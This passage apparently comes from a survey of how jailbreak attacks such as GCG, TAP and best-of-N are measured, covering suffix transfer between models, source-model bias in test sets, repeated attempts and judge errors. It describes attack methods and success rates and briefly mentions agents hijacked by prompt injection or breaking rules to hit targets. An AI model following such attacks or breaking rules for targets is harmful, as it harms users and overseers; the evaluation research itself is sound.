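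For chatbots, the boundary would separate refusing from complying. Suppose a suffix's strength were a single number, and model A complied above 3 and model B above 6. A search on A might stop at 4, which would fail on B, while a search on B might stop at 7, which would also work on A. This could explain the lopsided results for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. It could also explain why stronger prompts transfer better, since they are more likely to pass the second model's boundary if it is further away.

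The loss that GCG minimizes does not seem to predict well whether a suffix will work on other requests. Wertheizer and colleagues tried GCG suffixes, each built for one request on Mistral, on unrelated requests to the same model. The suffixes worked 51% of the time, and those with a higher loss did about as well as those with a lower one.

Boundaries can also differ between models with the same design and training data. Katzir and Elovici trained 101 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, an altered image built to fool one classifier also fooled 36% of the others. The attack placed each image just past that classifier's boundary, which probably kept this rate low.

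Katzir and Elovici then built matching sets of images on two such classifiers. The two sets gave the same result 80% of the time, but mostly because both images in a pair failed. When they excluded images that fooled no classifier, agreement fell to 27%. They concluded that without the tested model's weights, nobody can reliably predict whether a single altered image will transfer. But the average success rate depended heavily on the original image, so a tester may still be able to predict rates over many images.

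### Shared flaws or a resemblance between two models?

These findings support two readings of transfer. Angell and colleagues interpret their results as showing flaws that language models share. The other reading is that transfer shows only how much the tested model resembles the source.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, come closest to separating the two, because they controlled how the models were related. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 attack prompts from public benchmarks on all 150 models and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

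| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Prompts reliable on one model that are also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and dataset | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A prompt counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. In the bottom row, prompts that worked on one model often worked on another with different training data, which supports the idea that models share flaws. However, all 150 models had the same safety training, which may have given them some of the same weaknesses.

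The difference between the top two rows supports the other reading. Repeating the training run on the same data changed which prompts worked, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated a run with its original random seed, the correlation between the resulting models was only 0.844.

Some of the agreement between unrelated models also comes from prompts that are weak or strong on every model. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each request and each attack template. Models with the same base correlated more than models that shared only a dataset, and subtracting these averages widened the gap from 0.210 to 0.525. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models also showed a gap. It is unclear whether separate runs of much larger models would differ as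 much.

The public prompts were not fitted to any of these models. GCG fits its suffixes to the source model, so GCG suffixes probably transfer less well than one would expect from the table. Resemblance to the source therefore explains more of the transfer of GCG prompts than of handwritten ones. This is consistent with the higher success rates that Tan and colleagues found on fine-tuned versions of the source and that Hofer and colleagues found within the Qwen family.

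Resemblance to the source model is not enough, though, since suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama 2. A low success rate with transferred GCG prompts can therefore mean that a model is well defended, that it differs from the source, or both.

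## How does building tests against one model change a ranking?

A test set built on one model measures resemblance to that model as well as robustness, so it can put the tested models in the wrong order. Suppose that a tester has 1,000 prompts and three models, A, B and C. Of these prompts, 100 work on A, 100 on B and 200 on C, which makes C the weakest model. Some prompts work on several models: 40 on both A and B, 30 on both A and C, 50 on both B and C, and 10 on all three. If the tester keeps only the prompts that work on one model, the ASRs depend on which model that was:

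| Prompts in the set | ASR on A | ASR on B | ASR on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| The 100 that work on A | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| The 100 that work on B | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| The 200 that work on C | 15% | 25% | 100% |

C looks like the safest model in the set built on A, although it is the weakest overall. The general formula is:

ASR on the set = prompts that work on both the source and the tested model / prompts that work on the source

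Leaving the source model out of the comparison does not solve the problem. B still looks weaker than C in the set built on A, because B shares more of A's weaknesses. Keeping only A's prompts raises B's rate from 10% to 40%, but raises C's only from 20% to 30%.

In the example, 40 prompts work only on A, 20 only on B and 130 only on C. A tester who wanted a particular result could use just one of these groups, so that one model fails every time and the other two never fail.

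In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 285 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test to make one of three open models answer wrongly. When they searched only for edits that fooled the chosen model, the other two lost almost as much accuracy, with a difference that was rarely more than 5 percentage points, or about 14 questions. When they also required the other two models to keep answering correctly, they found edits that could change the ranking.

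The first of these results shows that a test built on one model does not always affect that model more than others. The edits had to preserve each question's meaning, which probably left little room to exploit one model's quirks. GCG has no such restriction on its suffixes.

### Prompts kept by luck

Chance can further exaggerate the source model's weakness. A chatbot's replies vary, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 prompts work on A 90% of the time and the other 950 work 5% of the time. If the tester tries each prompt once and keeps the ones that succeed, they will keep about 45 of the 50 stronger prompts and 47 of the 950 weaker ones.

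A's ASR on these 92 prompts is 100% because the tester kept only prompts that worked on A. If the tester samples new replies, about 43 of the prompts will work, and the ASR falls to about 46% although A has not changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. A ranking that used A's original replies and new replies from B and C would overstate A's ASR by about 54 percentage points.

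Testing the selected prompts on new replies removes the effect of luck, but because of how they were selected, their success rate still overestimates the rate for the full collection. They succeed on A 46% of the time, about five times the average of about 9% over all 1,000 prompts.

### Eighteen models as filters

Phang and colleagues did the most thorough study of how the source model affects a ranking, using each of 18 models to filter the same four sets of test questions. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models included several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, which were leading language classifiers at the time.

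The filtering algorithm, an adapted version of one called AFLite, works as follows:

1. Train the filter model on a small share of the training questions, and record how it represents every question internally.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, each using a different random part of the training questions.
3. Remove every test question that most of the simple classifiers answer correctly.
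4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round removes very few.

Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on what was left. They had trained the tested models separately from the filter models, so a model and its filter shared only their pretrained starting point. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Filtering with stronger models made the test harder for nearly every model. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger, perhaps because weak filters had kept the questions that mislead weak models.

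To measure the penalty on the source model, Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered with that model. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was the filter.

They interpret the changes in ranking in two ways. One is that filtering biases the test, making it unreliable for comparing models. The other is that a good filter leaves only questions that are hard for nearly every model, so scores fall close to chance and the ranking becomes mostly noise. On MNLI and SNLI, where the strongest filters left all 18 models scoring between about 35% and 45%, models with adjacent ranks differ by about 0.6 points on average. If 1,000 questions remained, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, so many of the ranks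 would be arbitrary.

Noise probably explains much of the reshuffling on those two tasks, where the best models had similar scores from the start. Six of them scored between 89.6% and 90.8% on the full MNLI set. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the scores stayed further apart and stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the order also depended on the filter.

Noise cannot explain why the source model ranks lower on tests built against it. Random changes would move some mid-ranked models up and others down, but every model whose rank changed on its own filtered set moved down. Bias therefore lowers the source model's rank, and noise adds to the changes among the other models.

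The filtered sets also contained more questions with disputed answers. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the stronger the filter, the less they had agreed about the questions it kept. Some of these questions may be hard, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that answers a mislabeled question correctly can lose points for it. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such questions and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

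### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

Phang and colleagues also looked at two existing datasets in which people wrote new questions and immediately saw whether a particular model got them wrong. The first, ANLI, has three rounds of questions of the same type as MNLI. The writers tried to fool a large BERT model in the first round and a large RoBERTa model in the second and third.

About half the tested models scored no better than chance on the first round, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance on the later rounds. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the rounds written to fool it. Guessing would get about a third of the questions right, so RoBERTa's lower score suggests that the writers had selected questions on which it tends to choose a particular wrong answer.

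The second dataset, AdversarialQA, has separate sets of questions written against three models. The sets written against stronger models were harder for all the tested models, and there were signs that the score of the model the writers had tried to fool dropped further. Only two of the models used to build these datasets, BERT and RoBERTa, were among the 18 tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the size of this extra drop. They advise against judging how hard such a dataset is by the score of the model it was written against.

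None of these experiments involved a gradient-based attack or a chatbot. Phang and colleagues studied filtered and human-written questions for older classifiers, so applying their results to GCG or AutoDAN prompts is an inference. The penalty on the source model could well be larger for GCG, because GCG fits each suffix to that model over hundreds of rounds, while AFLite only selects from existing questions.

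The scores would also bunch up near an ASR of zero if models refused every transferred prompt, whereas models that fail a multiple-choice test score near the level of guessing. In Hofer and colleagues' transfer test, for example, the OpenAI and Anthropic models all scored too close to zero to rank.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, suffixes built on Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, while suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often. If a tester kept only the suffixes that worked on the model they were built on, each set would make that model look like the weaker of the two. The gap would be wider in the set built on Qwen.

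### Direct and transferred attacks in HarmBench

More direct evidence comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attacks on 33 language models and defenses. Its researchers built universal GCG suffixes in two ways. For the direct test, they built suffixes separately on each open model. For the transfer test, they built one set on two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models, then used it on every model. The table gives the ASR on ordinary harmful requests. The last column is the highest rate that any attack in the study achieved on the model:

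| Tested model | No suffix | Suffixes built on the tested model | Suffixes built on Llama 2 and Vicuna | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 46.3% | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| Orca 2 13B | 44.0% | 28.8% | 63.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 73.3% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 75.5% | 46.0% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| Vicuna 7B (a source) | 21.5% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 90.0% |
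| Llama 2 7B (a source) | 0.0% | 20.0% | 16.8% | 34.5% |

Qwen 7B looks much weaker than Orca 2 7B in the direct test but much stronger in the transfer test, and the larger versions of the two models switch places in the same way. One would expect this reversal if the transferred suffixes worked less well on models unlike the ones they were built against, since Microsoft made Orca 2 by training Llama 2 further, while Alibaba trained Qwen from scratch.

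However, the direct test doesn't rank these two models reliably, because GCG worked badly on Orca. Suffixes built on Orca 2 13B produced fewer harmful replies than the plain requests did. Liu and colleagues' genetic AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of requests on Orca 2 7B, while no attack got above 79.5% on Qwen 7B. Orca is therefore probably the more vulnerable model, as the transfer test ranked it. But the transfer test exaggerated the gap, because it missed about a third of the successes that the direct test found on Qwen.

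Resemblance to the source models does not explain every row. Mistral 7B does not come from Llama 2, yet the transferred suffixes worked on it as well as suffixes built against it. It complied with nearly half of the requests with no attack added, so almost any attack may work on it.

The source models did not do unusually badly in the transfer test either. Llama 2 7B remained one of the most robust models, even though it was one of the four used to build the suffixes. In the three-model example, the source model fails every time because the tester discards the prompts that do not work on it. *HarmBench* also counted the prompts that did not work, so a well-defended source model can look robust in a set built partly on it if the search often finds no working prompt.

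The two columns of GCG results have a rank correlation of about 0.72 across the 19 open models that appear in both. Much of that agreement comes from the three Llama 2 models and R2D2 (a model trained to resist GCG), which are the four most robust models in both tests. Among the other 15, the correlation is 0.44. Transferred suffixes could therefore separate the strongly defended models from the rest, but they were much worse at ranking the others.

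### Two other attacks that change the order

*HarmBench* reports an even clearer reversal involving R2D2. When GCG built a separate suffix for each ordinary request, it succeeded on 0% of requests on R2D2 and 34.5% on Llama 2 7B. TAP, in which a language model writes and revises prompts, succeeded on 76.5% on R2D2 and only 5.5% on Llama 2. A tester who used only GCG would therefore rank R2D2 as safer, while TAP alone would put Llama 2 well ahead.

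Here the bias favors the model involved in building the prompts. R2D2's developers ran GCG against it throughout training and taught it to refuse the resulting prompts. The training also helped against other attacks, since R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR of the open models.

A transferred version of TAP shows what can happen when the source is one of the commercial models under comparison. The *HarmBench* researchers built one set of TAP prompts using GPT-4 both as the model under attack and as the judge. They also ran TAP separately against each model, with the open model Mixtral as the judge:

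| Tested model | TAP run on the tested model | TAP prompts built on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 43.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.0% | 32.7% |
| Claude 1 | 7.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro look about equally robust in the first column, but GPT-4 Turbo looks far weaker in the second. Using GPT-4 as the judge may have produced better prompts, which would help explain why the rates on the OpenAI models rose, but not why the rate on Gemini fell. TAP uses no gradients, so this result suggests that a fixed set of prompts can put the model it was built against, and related models, at a disadvantage even when every prompt is readable English.

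### Altered questions built on other models

Two older test sets used altered questions rather than harmful requests. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of alteration to GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. For the automatic attacks that needed a source model, they altered each question to fool one of three sources (BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models) and kept it only if it also fooled the other two. They hoped this would select for weaknesses that models share.

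The ranking of six large models changed between the ordinary and the altered questions. ELECTRA fell from first, with an average score of 93.2%, to fifth, with 41.7%. RoBERTa stayed fourth, with 50.2% on the altered questions, although it came from the same family as two of the models used to build them. Wang and colleagues take ELECTRA's lower score as evidence that the altered questions expose shared weaknesses and do not just penalize the models they were built against.

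Their result shows that a model can do badly on tests built against other models, but it does not rule out that such tests penalize the models they were built against. The test set also includes 193 questions from ANLI, which people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa scored lowest of the six models on these questions, with 13.5% and 16.6%, while ELECTRA tied for first with 26.9%. The comparison between ELECTRA and RoBERTa therefore depends on which part of the test set is used.

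Filtering for transfer can also distort a ranking. In the three-model example, 40 prompts work on both A and B, but only 10 of these work on C. On those 40 prompts, A and B would each have an ASR of 100%, and C, the weakest model, would appear the safest with an ASR of 25%.

Wang and colleagues also had people check the altered questions. For most automatic attacks, the combined checks for transfer, similarity to the original and agreement about the answer removed more than 85% of the successes. Without the human checks, many altered questions would have had unreliable labels, and the models would have looked less robust than they were.

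*DecodingTrust* (2023) allows a cleaner test of the source model's influence, because its researchers compared the same two models on sets built from three different sources. They altered GLUE questions to fool Alpaca, Vicuna or StableVicuna, all of them open models, and then gave the questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Neither of the tested models was a source:

| Source model | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 drop | GPT-3.5 drop |
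|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% | 32.0 points | 29.9 points |
| Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% | 28.6 points | 28.7 points |
| StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% | 24.3 points | 19.4 points |

GPT-4 had the higher average accuracy on all three sets, although its lead varied from 3.6 to 8.6 points. Building the tests against a different model does not always change the ranking, especially when one of the ranked models is clearly more capable. But when the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, GPT-3.5 did better on all three sets, while GPT-4 did better on the original *Adversarial GLUE* questions.

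The last two columns show how far accuracy fell from its level on unaltered questions. By that measure, GPT-4 was less robust than GPT-3.5 on two of the sets and about equal on the third. GPT-4 already had much of its lead in accuracy on the unaltered questions.

### Rankings that disagree for other reasons

Two safety tests can also rank models differently because they measure different things. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four tests. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether prompt injections can hijack them, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules when doing so makes performance targets easier to meet.

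Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.10 for the 11 models that completed all four tests. It is 1 if every test puts the models in the same order, and four random orderings would give 0.25 on average. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe of the 11 on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because two of the tests barely separated the models. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 11 models never failed, and Grok failed once in 50 cases. On AgentHarm, 10 of the 11 scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks, so different results on a few tasks could move a model several places in the ranking.

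Li and colleagues also report surprising AgentDojo scores. Attacks succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which ever failed InjecAgent. They attribute this to the models being so capable that they follow every instruction, including the injected ones. But when Hofer and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-5 in the same environment, only about 5% of attempts succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated their rates as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, their AgentDojo ranking would be reversed, and much of the disagreement with the other tests could disappear.

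Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found a specific cause for one disagreement. They used a language model to write new harmful requests based on real incidents, and compared the resulting ranking with that of an existing set of nine safety tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The tau between the two rankings was −0.016, so about half the pairs were in the opposite order, as expected by chance. Seven of the nine existing tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measure whether its replies contain harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670, so about 84% of pairs were in the same order.

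Separating different kinds of test may not always help this much. Ten models also had scores on HELM Safety, another collection of tests. Their overall HELM scores had a tau of 0.600 with the new ranking, and their scores on the refusal tests alone had a slightly lower tau of 0.511.

Deniz and colleagues also tested whether the models used to build their requests affected the ranking. They had originally tried each batch of requests on three small open models and used the results to bring the next batch closer to the right difficulty. They then repeated the process with three much stronger commercial models. The two sets of requests gave almost the same ranking of the tested models, with a tau of 0.928. The two sets may have shared many requests, but in a similar experiment with factual questions, the two runs had no questions in common and tau was 0.969.

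This is the best evidence that models can be used to build a test without distorting the ranking. But these models had much less influence over the requests than a source model has over a GCG suffix. They came from three different companies in both versions and only helped to adjust the difficulty. Another model wrote the requests, and a separate group of models helped to select the final set. GCG chooses every token by its effect on the source model, so this result gives little reason to expect GCG prompts to produce equally stable rankings.

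## Which other measurement choices make models look more or less robust?

A fixed test set penalizes the model used to generate it and that model's relatives. Running the attack separately on each model avoids this, but the scores still may not be comparable. Implementation details, the number of attempts and the choice of judge can each change an attack success rate (ASR) by more than 20 percentage points, often by different amounts for different models.

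Some of these effects are noise, which raises or lowers scores by chance and shrinks if the tester adds requests or repeats the search. Others are biases, which push a model's score in one direction however much data the tester collects. For example, the prescribed opening makes models that rarely start their replies that way look more robust than they are.

### Details of the implementation

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways that a careful researcher might choose. Each run used the same 100 requests and 250 rounds. They tried the suffix after every round and counted a success if any version worked:

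| Chat template | Filter for unusable suffixes | Precision of the weights | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | Standard | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's | Allows unusual characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

With a system prompt, the ASR varied between 71% and 85%. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance. Even the 14-point gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. The fall to 47% without a system prompt is much too large to be chance. If one paper tested a model with its system prompt and another tested a different model without one, the system prompt alone might explain a 30-point difference.

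These choices bias results within a study, since repeating the test with the same settings reproduces the same error. Whether the bias makes models look more or less robust depends on the setting.

Leaving an invisible space out of the prescribed opening makes Llama 2 look safer. Every Llama 2 reply starts with a space token, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Beyer and colleagues got an ASR of 91% when the prescribed opening included that token and 63% when it did not. The mistake does not affect models that start their replies without such a token. It is hard to notice because the space usually disappears when software converts the reply into text.

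Other mistakes make a model look less robust, such as counting GCG's token sequences as successes when nobody could send them as prompts. *AdversariaLLM* reports that in some runs, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the usual filters were sequences of this kind.

The software that generates a model's replies can also change them. To save time, testers often run several prompts of different lengths at once. With Llama 3.1 8B, *AdversariaLLM* found that replies generated this way matched the model's one-at-a-time replies in only 19% of cases with the standard software, compared with 71% with its own version. These changes are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason they would make the replies more or less harmful on average.

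### Too few requests, or the wrong ones

An ASR of 50% on 150 requests has a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. If two models score around 50% on separate samples of that size, their scores need to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both models on the same requests can detect somewhat smaller differences. Some papers use as few as 40 requests, and 20 successes in 40 give an interval of about 34% to 66%.

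Beyer and colleagues applied this kind of check to a published comparison of two commercial models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's researchers had reported that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that o1 answered 232 of 250 harmless requests and Claude answered 222. If the models were equally likely to answer, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The public test therefore could not establish that o1 refused fewer harmless requests, although OpenAI's larger internal tests did support that claim.

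A small sample of requests adds noise without favoring either model, but a poor choice of requests can add bias that more requests of the same kind won't remove. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attacks. Without any attack, Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of them and Vicuna 7B with 52%. Some were ordinary questions, such as how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. Such requests raise the ASR of any model that answers harmless questions, which makes helpful models look less robust.

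### One attempt or hundreds

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, which sends the plain request and varies how the model picks its tokens. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, they reported an ASR of 31% for GCG and 89% for their method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two rates measure different things. For GCG, Huang's team collected one reply per request, using the final suffix. For their own method, they collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success.

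Extra attempts raise the success rate just as trying several suffixes does. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If attempts are independent, a request that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has a 98% chance of counting as a success under the best-of-392 rule.

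The same effect probably explains part of the gap between two results for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues tested only the finished suffix and reported a 56% success rate, while Beyer and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of 250 rounds and reported 91%. The two tests also used different requests and judges.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 replies under every setting. One setting was the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The ASR for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. More varied replies made some requests less likely to succeed and gave others a small chance where they previously had almost none. These changes roughly canceled out for a single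 attempt, but the small new chances added up over 49 attempts.

Repetition alone can therefore look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat the plain requests from Chu and colleagues 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model, also based on the best of about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, and the harmless questions among the requests probably inflated all these rates.

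Giving every model the same number of attempts does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Suppose that model A complies every time with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, while model B has a 10% chance of complying with each of the 100:

| Counting rule | ASR on model A | ASR on model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 10% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 20% | 65% |
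| Success in all 10 attempts | 20% | about 0% |

B looks safer under the first and third rules and much weaker under the second. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The second rule suits a developer worried about attackers who can keep trying, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the third to measure how reliably an attack works. A comparison is misleading when it applies different rules to different models, or when readers use a figure from one rule to answer a question that calls for another.

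Rankings of real attacks do reverse in this way as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One uses a model trained to write suffixes, and the other randomly changes letters and capitals in the request. The trained model did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

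Estimating the result of 1,000 attempts from a smaller number can also introduce bias. If a request fails 100 times, the obvious estimate of p is zero, which predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this simple method was off by an average of 12 percentage points, and it never overestimated the rate. Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by modeling how p varies between requests. For large N, their model gives:

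share of requests that still resist after N attempts ≈ C / N^a

C and a are constants fitted to the data. The larger a is, the faster resistance falls. If a is 0.4, the share that still resists falls by a factor of about 2.5 with ten times as many attempts. Two models with the same ASR on one attempt can have different values of a, so one can become much less robust than the other as attempts increase.

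Counting attempts also misses much of the computation an attack uses. GCG uses most of its computation to find a suffix, while random letter changes take almost no computation to make but need many replies. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the computation for searching and for collecting replies separately. A tester who matches only the number of replies lets GCG use much more computation, and one who matches only the total computation may give the random changes thousands of extra tries.

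### How judge errors change a score

A judge can miss harmful replies or raise false alarms about harmless ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it correctly marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. If the attack truly succeeds with probability α, then correct detections make up TPR × α of all replies and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α). Adding them gives:

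expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe models can get very different scores. In their example, the attack truly succeeds half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. But its mistakes on the two models are of different kinds:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
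| Second model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful replies from the first model and raises more false alarms about the second. These errors account for the entire 14-point gap, so testing a million requests would only measure the bias more precisely. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% on both models.

A judge's false positives matter most for very robust models. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected ASR is 5.9%. About 85% of the recorded successes would be false positives. A ranking of several such models could depend mostly on which models' refusals the judge most often mislabels as successes.

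Repeated attempts make this worse, because every reply is another chance for a false positive. With an FPR of 1% and independent mistakes, a model that never gives a harmful reply would still have a 98% chance of at least one recorded success in 392 attempts. Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes on similar replies, so this chance would probably rise more slowly with each attempt, but false positives can only raise it.

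### How much real judges disagree

Changing the judge has reversed which of two commercial models looked more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as measured by a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The comparison between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also depended on the judge. On 313 harmful requests, an automatic judge rated 274 of o1's replies (88%) and 247 of Claude's (79%) as safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's replies and 90% of Claude's as safe, too close to show a clear difference. The automatic judge underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5.

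Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on almost 5.3 million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. One judge came from HarmBench and the other from StrongREJECT, a test set with a stricter definition of success. The gap between their results varied, so the choice of judge can affect rankings. It reached 25 percentage points on some attacks and 24 on some models, and it differed even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so they could not say which judge was wrong in which cases.

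*HarmBench* found that changing the number of tokens models could write could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. Longer replies tended to produce lower rates. As Chouldechova and colleagues argue, adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so the drop probably comes from the judge. If a tester allowed models different reply lengths, the one with longer replies would look safer.

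*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. The replies came from plain requests and from attacks such as GCG and PAIR. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges often did little better than guessing. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

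These figures come from unusually difficult cases. People labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. The figures therefore do not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The result still matters, because an ASR counts replies that a judge has marked as harmful.

The study also shows how judge errors can inflate the success rate of an attack that makes many attempts. Best-of-N, which randomly changes the letters of a request, tried up to 10,000 versions per request. In one comparison it had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of replies the judge marked harmful that people agreed were harmful.

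This correction may go too far, because ASR counts requests, not replies. If a request has five marked replies and each has an independent 30% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. The researchers recommend collecting several marked replies per request for this reason.

### Judge instructions and unclear replies

When the judge is a language model, its verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each set to judge the same replies from six models to 400 plain HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Rewording the instructions without changing the judge's assigned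 role or method moved one model's score by up to 20.1 percentage points.

Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the set. The rate for these requests changed by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. A test without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to the wording.

The rankings were also more stable than the scores. On average, switching from one set of instructions to another changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models, and DeepSeek V3 always came last. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places, scoring 7.9% and 5.8% with one set and 15.0% and 16.8% with another. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate. Each wording biases the scores in the same way every time the tester repeats the test, and some wordings were stricter for almost every model.

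Another choice is how to score a reply that neither helps nor refuses. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) studied this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, using 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their main judge, GPT-4o, scored harmful replies 0, ambiguous ones 0.5 and safe ones 1. On the 16 models they also scored with a Llama judge, GPT-4o marked 55% of the HarmBench replies as ambiguous.

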